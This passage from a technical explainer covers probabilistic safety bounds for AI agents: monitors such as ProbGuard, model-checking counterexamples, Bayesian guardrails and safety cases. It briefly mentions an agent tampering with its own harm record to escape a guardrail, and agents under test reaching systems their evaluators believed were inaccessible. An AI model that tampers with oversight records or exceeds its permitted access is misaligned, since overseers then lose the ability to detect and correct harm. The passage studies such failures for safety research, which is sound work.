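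The threshold does not bound the unsafe rate. A threshold of 0.9 allows a predicted risk of up to 10%, but 14% of outcomes with warnings were unsafe. The agent can ignore a warning, and the prediction may be wrong.

In a driving simulator, the same monitor also predicted collisions and traffic violations by driving software that does not use a language model. It warned before every violation. At a threshold of 0.7, warnings came up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At 0.3, it raised no false alarms, and the longest warning came 15.84 seconds ahead.

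ProbGuard has a PAC guarantee that the predicted probability is within a chosen margin of the true one. For a margin of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, the household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000 runs. The experiments used 30, as the researchers acknowledge, so the guarantee does not cover the results, although they show that the monitor was useful in these tests. Even for a single probability estimated directly, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 25 percentage points with 30 runs.

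With so few runs, the estimated risk depends heavily on the estimation method. Thirty always-careful runs include no deletion 74% of the time, and raw frequencies then give an estimated risk of 0. ProbGuard's household version adds 1 to the count of every transition that the designer considers possible, which here gives 1/32 ≈ 3.1%. The true risk is 0.99%, and the data alone only rule out risks above 9.5%. Adding 1 avoids a false claim of perfect safety, but the 3.1% comes mostly from the added count.

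The guarantee also assumes that the predicates capture everything about the past that affects the future. Suppose the file agent tosses a coin at the start to choose between always-careful and always-quick, and the predicates do not record the result. Collecting more runs reduces sampling error, but the learned chain still predicts a 2.4% risk whenever the agent is in W, when the true risk is either 3.85% or 0.99%, depending on the coin.

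Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety on language-model agents, but find its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

### When the agent or its setting changes

All these intervals describe the system that produced the data. Suppose an update to the underlying model raises the risk of a careful step from 0.001 to 0.003, which brings the risk of a run to 2.9%, as calculated earlier. The old interval excludes the new value, and more data from before the update would only narrow the interval around the old value.

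New runs can reveal the change, but slowly. Suppose the operator raises an alarm if there are four or more deletions in 100 runs. If nothing has changed, there is a 1.8% chance of a false alarm. After the update, the chance of an alarm is 33%, so the operator would probably miss the change in the first 100 runs.

A safer rule is to restart the count whenever the model, prompt, tools or permissions change, and to keep old data only for transitions that the change cannot affect. We can also widen the intervals so that worst-case planning allows for changes in advance. The 1.96% bound computed above holds even if the risk of a careful step changes at every step, provided it stays between 0.0005 and 0.002. We can't choose the interval's width from past runs alone, because it depends on future changes.

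We need similar care when an agent moves to new users. If 30 users each provide 1,000 runs, we have 30,000 runs but only 30 samples of how users differ. Suppose none of the 30 has a folder layout that makes the agent dangerous. If they are a random sample, we can conclude at 95% confidence that at most 9.5% of users have such a layout. More runs per user would not lower this bound.

A monitor can itself cause such a change. ProbGuard learns its chain from runs without warnings and does not update it during deployment. Once a warning enters the prompt, the agent may behave differently than it did in those runs. The prediction can still justify the first warning, but estimating the risk afterwards requires data from runs with warnings.

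## Finding out why a probability bound fails

If a model checker finds that always-careful violates "F has probability at most 0.5%", that verdict alone doesn't help anyone repair the agent. But because the requirement is a safety property, a finite set of runs is enough to show the violation, and those runs may also reveal its cause.

*Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) defines a counterexample to "the probability of reaching F is at most b" as a set of finite paths that end on their first visit to F and have a total probability above b. No path in the set is the beginning of another, so their probabilities can be added. A smallest counterexample has as few paths as possible and, among counterexamples of that size, the highest total probability.

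For always-careful and the 0.5% bound, this is the earlier set of seven runs (W F, W W F and so on), with a total probability of 0.520%. Replacing the seventh run with the eighth gives 0.515%, which still exceeds the bound, but by less.

### Finding the most probable paths

Han and Katoen (2007), in *Counterexamples in probabilistic model checking*, showed that finding the most probable path to F is a shortest-path problem, like the ones route planners solve. This leads to a simple method for finding a smallest counterexample:

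1. Give each transition with probability p the length −ln p, and end every path at F.
2. Find the shortest path from the initial state to F. Lengths add up along a path while probabilities multiply, so this is also the most probable path.
3. Find the second shortest path, the third and so on, and add up their probabilities.
4. Stop once the total exceeds b.

The result is a smallest counterexample because no k paths have a higher total probability than the k most probable ones. For always-careful, staying in W has length 0.106 and moving to F has length 6.908, so the shortest path is W F (6.908), followed by W W F (7.014).

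If the requirement has a deadline of h steps, the search must ignore longer paths. Finding the most probable path then takes time proportional to h times the number of transitions.

### When there are too many paths

A counterexample needs more paths as the bound gets closer to the true risk, and loops can make the number enormous. Suppose the model of always-careful also records which of two subfolders the agent looked at last. W splits into two states, and each unfinished step leads to either one with equal probability. The risk does not change, but 2^(k−1) paths now reach F on step k.

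| Bound on F | Paths needed with one working state | Paths needed with two working states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7 | 103 |
| 0.9% | 23 | about 6.4 million |

Even a single loop can greatly increase the number of paths needed to refute a bound. If each careful step were a thousand times less likely to reach D or F, the overall risk would still be 0.99%, but refuting the 0.5% bound would take almost 7,000 paths.

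Han and colleagues found that in a protocol for electing a leader among computers, the number of paths can grow doubly exponentially with inputs such as the number of computers. They therefore represent the paths with regular expressions. For always-careful, the expression W W* F, where W* means any number of W's, covers every path to F. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum, 2008) instead groups paths that are likely to give a developer similar information.

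### The part of the model that breaks the bound

A critical subsystem is a part of the model that breaks the bound by itself. To test whether a set of states is critical, we delete all other states except F and redirect every transition into a deleted state to a harmless final state. This cannot raise the probability of F, so if the remaining part breaks the bound, the whole model does too.

For always-careful, W alone is a critical subsystem for every bound below 0.99%, because the subsystem keeps W's loop. In the version with two working states, each state alone has a risk of only 0.18%, so a counterexample to the 0.5% bound must include both, but it is still much easier to read than 103 paths.

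The two kinds of counterexample can suggest different causes. For example, if the bound on F is 0.2% for the file agent that makes a backup first and is careful afterwards, the smallest set of paths is W F and W B F. The agent erases a file while backing up in the first path and while working in the second. The smallest critical subsystem contains only the initial state, where the agent repeats the backup action until it has a backup. The risk from these repeated attempts is 0.002/0.902 ≈ 0.22%, so the backup action alone breaks the bound.

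*Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* (Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, 2014) also describes counterexamples at the level of the code that defines the model. In PRISM's language, for instance, this code consists of commands that each produce many transitions. A smallest critical command set contains as few commands as possible while still breaking the bound, so the developer can see from it which lines to look at. *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (2013) reports that solvers find small command sets quickly but often cannot prove that no smaller one exists.

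### Computing a small subsystem

Wimmer and others find a smallest critical subsystem with a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program where some unknowns must be whole numbers. For a Markov chain, each state s has a switch, which is 1 if we keep the state and 0 if we delete it, and a number z(s) between 0 and the value of the switch. The program minimises the number of switches set to 1 under two conditions:

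- z(s) is at most the expected value of z after one step, where F counts as 1 and D as 0.
- At the initial state, z is above the bound b.

Any z that meets the first condition is at most the true probability of reaching F, so a solution proves that the agent violates the bound.

In *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019) call such a z a Farkas certificate, after Farkas' lemma about systems of linear inequalities. For always-careful, z(W) = 0.006 is one, because the expected value after a step is 0.001 + 0.899 × 0.006 ≈ 0.0064, which is above 0.006. This proves that the risk is at least 0.6%. A safety certificate requires the reverse inequality, so its value must be at least its expected next value.

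The certificate is valid only if every run almost surely reaches F or a harmless final state. Otherwise, even z(W) = 1 would pass the check for the always-wait policy. Tools therefore first remove loops in which the agent can stay forever, as interval iteration does.

The states where z is positive form a critical subsystem, and every critical subsystem has a certificate that is positive only on its own states. Finding a smallest critical subsystem therefore means finding a certificate with as many zeros as possible. Funke and colleagues prove that deciding whether a critical subsystem with at most k states exists is NP-complete, even for chains without loops, so there is probably no fast algorithm that works for every model. If the chain is a tree, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

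The faster method solves an ordinary linear program for a certificate, then solves it again with a large penalty on the entries that were small, which pushes many of them to zero. It doesn't guarantee the smallest subsystem.

Jantsch, Harder and colleagues (2020), in *SWITSS*, tested an improved version of this method on four standard models.

| Model | States | Longest time for five rounds |
|---|---|---|
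| Agreement between computers | 786 | 3.5 seconds |
| Anonymous web browsing | 27,849 | 192 seconds |
| File transfer with retransmissions | 31,749 | 366 seconds |
| Shared data channel | 66,720 | 513 seconds |

The exact integer program exceeded its 20-minute limit on all four models, so we don't know how close the subsystems were to the smallest possible. On smaller models where the exact method finished, the fast method did well.

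An older tool, COMICS, builds a subsystem by adding probable paths until the subsystem violates the bound. It recomputes the subsystem's probability after each addition, so it slows down as the bound rises. Funke and colleagues found that on a file-transfer model with 15,875 states, one of COMICS's two modes reported an error at higher bounds and the other ran out of memory. The running time of their method did not depend on the bound.

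A certificate is easy to check independently, but SWITSS allows a small tolerance for rounding errors. If the bound is extremely close to the true risk, the check should use exact arithmetic.

### When the policy is still open

If a bound has to hold under every policy, a counterexample must include a policy that breaks it. For the file agent and a 2% bound, one counterexample is the always-quick policy with the paths W F and W W F, whose probabilities add up to 2.96%.

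All the paths must come from the same policy. Otherwise we could add the probabilities of reaching F by a quick step (2%), a careful step (0.1%), two quick steps (0.96%), and a careful step followed by a quick one (1.8%). The total would be 4.86%, although no policy has a risk above 3.85%.

A Farkas certificate can also include the policy. It has a number for each action in each state, which we can think of as the expected number of times the agent takes that action. With 1.9 for "quick" and 0 for "careful", the expected number of times the agent leaves W is 0.52 × 1.9 = 0.988, which is below the limit of 1, and the probability of reaching F is 0.02 × 1.9 = 3.8%. This proves that some policy has a risk of at least 3.8%. That policy takes quick steps, because the number for "quick" is positive.

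For a large MDP, the policy itself may be hard to understand. *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) represents the policy's decisions as a small decision tree instead of listing part of the MDP.

A single policy is not always enough to show why a requirement fails. An artificial example is the requirement "F has probability at most 3%, or D has probability at most 98%", where each half has to hold under every policy. The always-quick policy violates the first half and the always-careful policy violates the second, so the requirement fails. But no single policy can violate both halves, because the probabilities of F and D would then add up to more than 101%. Chadha and Viswanathan use an example of this form to argue that a counterexample must sometimes be an MDP that still allows a choice of actions. Finding the smallest such MDP is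 NP-complete. However, by deleting states and transitions one at a time, we can quickly reach an MDP from which nothing more can be deleted without losing the violation.

### Refining a coarse model

Counterexamples also help check models that are too large to analyse directly. We can merge states into groups and check the resulting coarse MDP, in which each group has the actions of all its members. If the coarse MDP meets the bound, so does the original, but if the coarse MDP breaks the bound, the merging may be the cause.

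For example, suppose an agent takes only careful steps in shared folders (state W) and only quick steps in its own scratch folders (state S), and never moves between them. Merging W and S gives a state with both actions and a maximum risk of 3.85%, which exceeds a 2% bound. The counterexample consists of two quick steps, but an agent that starts in W cannot take any. We split the merged state back into W and S and find that the risk from W is 0.99%, which is within the bound.

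Chadha and Viswanathan treat a counterexample as genuine if the detailed model can match each of its steps with at least the same probability while staying in the same groups. If it can't, their method splits a group and checks the new model, repeating this until it either proves the bound or finds a genuine violation.

Critical subsystems can also save work when a designer compares many versions of an agent. If a subsystem of one version breaks the bound, the designer can reject every version that shares that subsystem without checking each one.

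### When the agent reaches its goal too rarely

Now suppose the requirement is "D has probability at least 99.5%". Always-careful violates it, but the requirement is live, so no finite set of paths is enough to show the violation.

In a finite Markov chain, we can complete the argument with a region that excludes D and that the agent cannot leave. The evidence consists of the region, a check that no transition leaves it, and a set of paths that enter it without visiting D and have a total probability above 0.5%. For always-careful, the region is F and the paths are the same seven as before. For always-wait, the region is W, where the agent starts, so the path has no steps.

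If the requirement covers every policy, the evidence also includes a policy that keeps the agent in the region. Once we remove loops like "wait", every run almost surely ends in D or F. A lower limit on D is then equivalent to an upper limit on F, so the methods above apply directly.

An infinite chain may have no such region. For example, a walk that moves up with probability 2/3 and down with probability 1/3 can reach 0 from every state, but its probability of reaching 0 from 1 is just 1/2. The safety certificate V(x) = 1/2ˣ refutes the claim that the walk from 1 reaches 0 with probability at least 60%, because it bounds this probability above by V(1) = 50%.

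### Deciding what to repair

A counterexample shows how the model breaks the bound, but the fault may be in the policy, the model or the requirement.

I would check the model first. The seven paths for always-careful rely on an estimated risk of 0.001 per careful step. The earlier margin of error for that estimate was 0.0005 to 0.002, so the risk of a run could be as low as 0.498%, which meets the 0.5% bound. More data would then be more useful than a new policy. The paths may also contain a transition that cannot happen in the real system, or one whose probability comes mainly from a count the designer added.

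If the paths are realistic, the next step is to check whether another policy avoids them. The counterexample to the 2% bound under always-quick points to the policy as the problem, because always-careful also finishes the job and meets the bound. The same analysis works for learned policies, since holding the policy fixed gives an ordinary Markov chain. *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (2022) uses the shortest-path method in apprenticeship learning, where agents learn from demonstrations. If the policy is a language model, a developer could look up the prompt at each state on a path and see where the model chose the risky action.

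A smallest counterexample leaves out everything not needed to exceed the bound, so repairing the cause it reveals may not be enough. In the backup example, preventing the backup action from overwriting files lowers the total risk only from 1.21% to 0.99%, still far above the 0.2% bound, and the next counterexample would consist entirely of careful steps.

Sometimes no available policy can meet the requirement, as when we asked for at most 0.5% for F and at least 99% for D. The developer then needs either a safer action or a different requirement. The requirement may also be wrong. If the seven paths show the agent deleting temporary files it created, the label F is too broad, and the developer should correct it before changing the agent.

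## Judging whether a probability bound is enough against catastrophic failure

If an agent meets its bound, no counterexample exists, but someone still has to decide whether the bound is good enough. A 1% chance of losing a file may be acceptable. Choosing a bound is much harder for a failure that could kill many people, and establishing that the true risk is below that bound is harder still.

### The case for quantitative guarantees

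*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees, as developers in other safety-critical industries do. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to pass rigorous certification. These industries accept a small stated risk. Civil aviation, for example, generally tolerates system failures that would destroy the aircraft if they occur less than about once per billion flight hours.

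The approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

For the file agent, the table of transition probabilities is the world model, and "F has probability at most 2%" is the specification. The verifier is a program that checks a certificate such as V(W) = 1/101.

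Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Tests and automated attacks on the system reach level 5 at most, while a sound upper bound on the probability of failure is level 9. They consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough for dangerous systems, because tests can miss serious failures. For example, evaluators examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

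Another argument for this kind of guarantee is that outsiders can check it. The developer has to state every assumption behind the number, so a regulator can challenge each one.

### A bound that allows for several theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that does not require knowing the right world model. The guardrail assigns a prior probability to each of many theories of the world and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Before each action, it finds the highest probability of harm under any theory that is still plausible, and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

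A theory is plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total probability of that theory and all more probable ones. Let p be the prior probability of the true theory and δ the permitted error rate. If α is below δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory remains plausible forever, so the guardrail's risk estimate is never too low.

The proof applies Ville's inequality to the reciprocal of the true theory's current probability, which is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1/p. The reciprocal therefore has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/(δp), so there is at most a δ chance that the true theory's probability ever falls to δp.

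Suppose there are two theories about the file agent. Under the safe theory, a careful step erases a file with probability 0.1%, and under the risky theory with probability 1%. Their prior probabilities are 90% and 10%. The guardrail checks only whether each step erases a file, and uses δ = 5% and α = 0.004. At the start, the average predicted risk is 0.19%, but the guardrail uses a risk of 1%. After 367 careful steps without a deletion, it drops the risky theory and uses 0.1%. If the risky theory is true, the chance that 367 careful steps erase nothing is 2.5%.

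The guarantee fails if the true theory is not on the list. If the true theory has a very low prior probability, α must be tiny, and the guardrail must consider many theories. Bengio and colleagues tested this with an agent that chose among ten actions, some of which could cause an explosion. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee required α to be below 0.00005. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which kept both deaths and rewards low. With moderate values of α, it did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions.

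### Where these programmes stood in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding a programme based on Dalrymple's ideas in 2024. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the plan had changed by May 2026 because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann now runs the programme and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. The programme will end in late 2027. It now works mainly on verifying what AI systems produce,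 such as software and control systems, a more modest goal than building a gatekeeper for the most powerful AI.

Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a predictor that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the Bayesian predictor, which the 2024 bound requires, minimizes Scientist AI's training objective. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail for existing models.

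LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical argument that, under stated assumptions, training is extremely unlikely to give the predictor hidden goals. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

Neither programme has produced a guarantee for a general-purpose agent. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for a language-model agent's whole plan.

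### Rates too small to test

Suppose a system is allowed at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Supporting this limit at 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, by the zero-failure calculation for learned models. Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, made this argument about safety-critical software in 1993.

Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the time to 34 years, but only if the test conditions match those of real use. People may also behave differently once a system is common. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them.

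Even modest claims about failure rates take more testing than they seem to. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a car drives a million miles without needing an intervention, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. Establishing that bound with 95% confidence would take about three million miles without an intervention.

A proof can establish probability bounds too small for any test to support. For example, an earlier certificate showed that a certain random walk passes 100 with probability below 10⁻⁶⁰. However, the proof applies only to the model.

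### When the argument itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk estimate is conditional on the argument behind it being sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the reported risk of catastrophe is 10⁻⁹. If the argument behind that figure has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening if it is flawed, the possible flaw adds a risk of 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵. The overall risk is therefore about 10,000 times the reported one. Proving a bound of 10⁻⁶⁰ instead would barely change the overall risk, because nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

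A 0.1% chance of a flaw in an argument is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and not every serious error leads to a retraction. They also describe a particle accelerator safety study that put the risk of one type of disaster below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The study's argument had about 30 steps, so even a 0.01% chance of an error in each would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed. Researchers did find a flaw, but only after the accelerator had been running for five years. The corrected risk estimate was even lower.

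Assumptions about what an agent can reach can also be wrong. In 2026, agents under test reached real systems that their evaluators had believed were inaccessible. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported one case involving an unreleased OpenAI model.

If an estimate as small as 10⁻⁹ is flawed, the true risk is more likely to be higher than lower, because almost any other value is higher.

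Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can plan a catastrophe reliably, the world must be predictable enough to model. This second argument seems weaker, because an attacker needs to predict only one route to disaster, while the verifier's model has to cover all of them.

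The bound itself can allow for a flawed model in several ways. One is to check the requirement against a set of models, as with the interval MDPs earlier. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour, which is hard to predict with precise probabilities. Another is to assume the model may be wrong with some probability at each step and count every such error as a violation. For always-careful, a 0.1% chance of an error per step raises the bound from 0.99% to 1.96%.

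A second, independent argument can greatly lower the total risk. If two arguments each support a risk of 10⁻⁹ and each has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, both are flawed with probability 10⁻⁶. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% when both are flawed, the total risk is about 10⁻⁸, compared with about 10⁻⁵ for one argument. But if the two share an assumption that has a 0.01% chance of being false, that assumption alone adds 10⁻⁶ to the risk.

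A conservative prior lets us combine a proof with test results. Suppose we are 99.9% confident in a proof that an improved file agent erases a file with probability at most 10⁻⁹ per run. We don't know the risk if the proof is wrong, so we assume the value that makes the result worst. Before any tests, that value is certain failure, which gives a 0.1% risk for the next run. After 1,000 clean runs rule out certain failure, the worst case is a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per run, which is low enough to have escaped notice but high enough to matter. The overall risk falls to about 4 in 10 million for the next run and 0.025% over the next 1,000 runs. Neither the proof nor the tests could support these figures alone. The calculation still requires an honest figure for our confidence in the proof, and test runs that resemble later use.

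### Harm that the specification misses

The label F covers erased files, so an agent that moves a file where its owner will never find it does as much damage without entering F. A rough definition of harm that works for ordinary behaviour may fail when an agent searches hard for ways to finish its task, because the agent may find such gaps.

Some concepts are too vague to define with a list of bad states. For example, it is unclear exactly which advice from a chatbot counts as harmful, and the answer may depend on what the user does with it. Judging other harms involves comparing runs, because whether the agent caused a loss depends on what would have happened without it. Ammann's programme therefore includes specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing.

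One option is to forbid more than necessary. A ban on all deletions is easy to specify, but it also stops the agent from removing its own temporary files. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining safety for the whole system instead of its parts. For example, we can define a collision for a self-driving car even if we can't define correct object recognition.

Bengio and colleagues treat different interpretations of harm as different theories, so the guardrail can use the most cautious plausible one. They also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. Until the tampering starts, the theories "the record shows actual harm" and "the record shows whatever someone wrote in it" make the same predictions, so data can't distinguish them. If α is small enough, both remain plausible, and the guardrail could then block the first act of tampering, provided that the first theory counts tampering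 as harm.

### Violations of different sizes

A 1% limit on F treats all violations alike. Suppose one agent erases a single file in 1% of runs, and another erases a single file in 0.9% of runs and an archive of a million files in 0.1%. Both meet the limit, but the expected loss per run is 0.01 files for the first agent and about 1,000 for the second.

A societal risk curve sets a separate limit for each size of loss. Suppose the probability of losing k files or more may be at most 1%/k. The expected loss is the sum of these probabilities over all k, so for an archive of a million files it is at most about 0.14 files per run. If the possible loss has no upper limit, the expected loss can be infinite. A limit of 1%/k² keeps the expected loss below 0.017 files however large the archive is. Each limit on the curve is an ordinary bound on the probability of reaching a set of states, so the earlier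 methods for proving such bounds still apply.

For a catastrophe, even a very small probability can mean a large expected loss. Ord and colleagues consider an accelerator accident that destroys the Earth, then home to 6.5 billion people. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of the accident must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a 0.01% chance of being flawed, the probability of the accident given a flawed argument would have to be below 0.15%. These figures are illustrative, but Ord and colleagues could not find a plausible combination of the two probabilities that met the limit without substantial further argument.

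*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that a larger possible loss justifies action at a lower probability. One objection is that anyone could then block any project by claiming that it might destroy the world. The paper replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, which answers the objection for AI but does not determine when a probability is small enough to ignore. Ord and colleagues note that an action such as dropping a pencil has no plausible mechanism for causing disaster, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous.

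### Many systems at once

A bound for one system does not limit the combined risk from all systems. The union bound covers how risk adds up over copies, but two other problems remain.

Systems can jointly cause harm even when each follows its own rules. For example, two agents might each hold a copy of a file, with permission to delete it if another copy exists. If both check at the same moment, each sees the other's copy and both delete, leaving no copies. To prevent this, the specification has to forbid any joint state with no copies left, and the world model has to include both agents.

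Safety arguments for different systems may also share a flaw. Suppose 1,000 systems each have a claimed risk of 10⁻⁹, based on an argument with a 0.1% chance of being flawed. If the argument is flawed, each system that relies on it has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. With 1,000 independent arguments, the probability of at least one catastrophe is about 1%. If all the systems rely on the same argument, the probability is only about 0.1%, but a flaw would lead to ten catastrophes on average. A shared argument is therefore better if one catastrophe would be as bad as ten, but worse if society could recover from one and not from ten.

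### Who chooses the number

Mathematics can show whether an agent meets a 2% limit on the probability of catastrophic failure, but it can't determine whether that limit is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues want people to set such limits through collective deliberation, and Ammann's programme funds research on how people with different attitudes to risk could agree on them.

The people who benefit from a risk are often not the ones who bear it. Suppose each of the file agent's steps costs its operator 1 cent, and a lost file costs the folder's owner $10. Switching from always-careful to always-quick saves the operator 8 cents per run but costs the owner an extra 29 cents on average. If the operator chooses the limit and owes the owner no compensation, always-quick looks better to the operator.

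*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) found that AI companies did not seem to use risk thresholds, which are explicit limits on acceptable risk, when deciding whether to develop or release a system. Where companies had set limits, they based them on capabilities, such as how much a model can help with a cyberattack. The paper discusses using risk thresholds to make these decisions directly or to inform them indirectly, for example by working out which capabilities make the risk too high.

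Capability thresholds are easier to test, but they don't specify how much risk is acceptable. They were still the usual approach in April 2026, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). In September, Lehane wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that OpenAI wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety rules, also based on capabilities. Such a law would move part of the decision from companies to the government, but someone would still have to decide how much risk each threshold permits.

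*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also criticises the inconsistent use of marginal risk, the difference in risk from some baseline. The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. For example, always-careful adds 0.99 percentage points of risk compared with always-wait but removes 2.86 compared with always-quick.

### Certain safety and safety cases

One alternative is to require that the catastrophe never happens. In a finite chain, whether this holds depends only on the transition graph. This requirement removes the need to choose an acceptable risk, but the argument can still be wrong, because the graph may omit a transition that exists in reality.

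Such a requirement is most useful when something simpler than the agent can enforce it. If the operating system denies the file agent permission to delete files, the proof depends on the operating system rather than the agent's policy. W and D then form a safe region. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. For broader tasks, a closed safe region may rule out most useful actions.

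We can also make some failures reversible. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for 30 days and their owners fail to notice 5% of deletions in that time, always-careful causes a permanent loss in about 0.05% of runs. This doesn't help with a catastrophe that nobody can undo.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses how to apply this practice from older safety-critical industries to frontier AI. A probability bound can be one piece of evidence in a safety case, alongside tests, access controls and shutdown plans. The file agent's safety case might combine the 0.99% bound with evidence that the transition probabilities are right and that the recycle bin works.

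Presenting a weak argument as a safety case doesn't make it strong. If every part of the case relies on the same assumption about what the agent can reach, an error in that assumption can undermine the whole case. A safety case is most valuable when its parts would fail for different reasons and someone other than the developer tries to refute it.

Developers may need such arguments before training as well as before release, since a model can cause harm during development. In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. That condition includes no probability, so an outsider could not tell from it when the evidence would be enough.

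### Questions to ask about a bound

Anyone who offers a probability bound as evidence of safety should be able to answer these questions:

1. Which event does the bound cover, and which serious harms fall outside that definition?
2. Does it apply to a step, a run, a year or the system's whole life, and to how many copies?
3. Does it hold for every policy, or only for one? Is that exactly the policy in use, including its sampling settings, tools and permissions?
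4. Which numbers in the model come from data, and how much does the bound change if they are at the unfavourable end of their margins of error?
5. What is the chance that the argument is flawed, and how likely is a catastrophe in that case? If the product of these two numbers is larger than the bound, why rely on the bound?
6. Who has checked the proof and its assumptions independently, and what do the supporting arguments have in common?
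7. How large is the worst loss that the bound permits, and can anyone reverse it?
8. What observation would show that the model is wrong, and what happens to the agent then?
9. Who chose the acceptable risk, who benefits from it, and did the people who bear it have a say?
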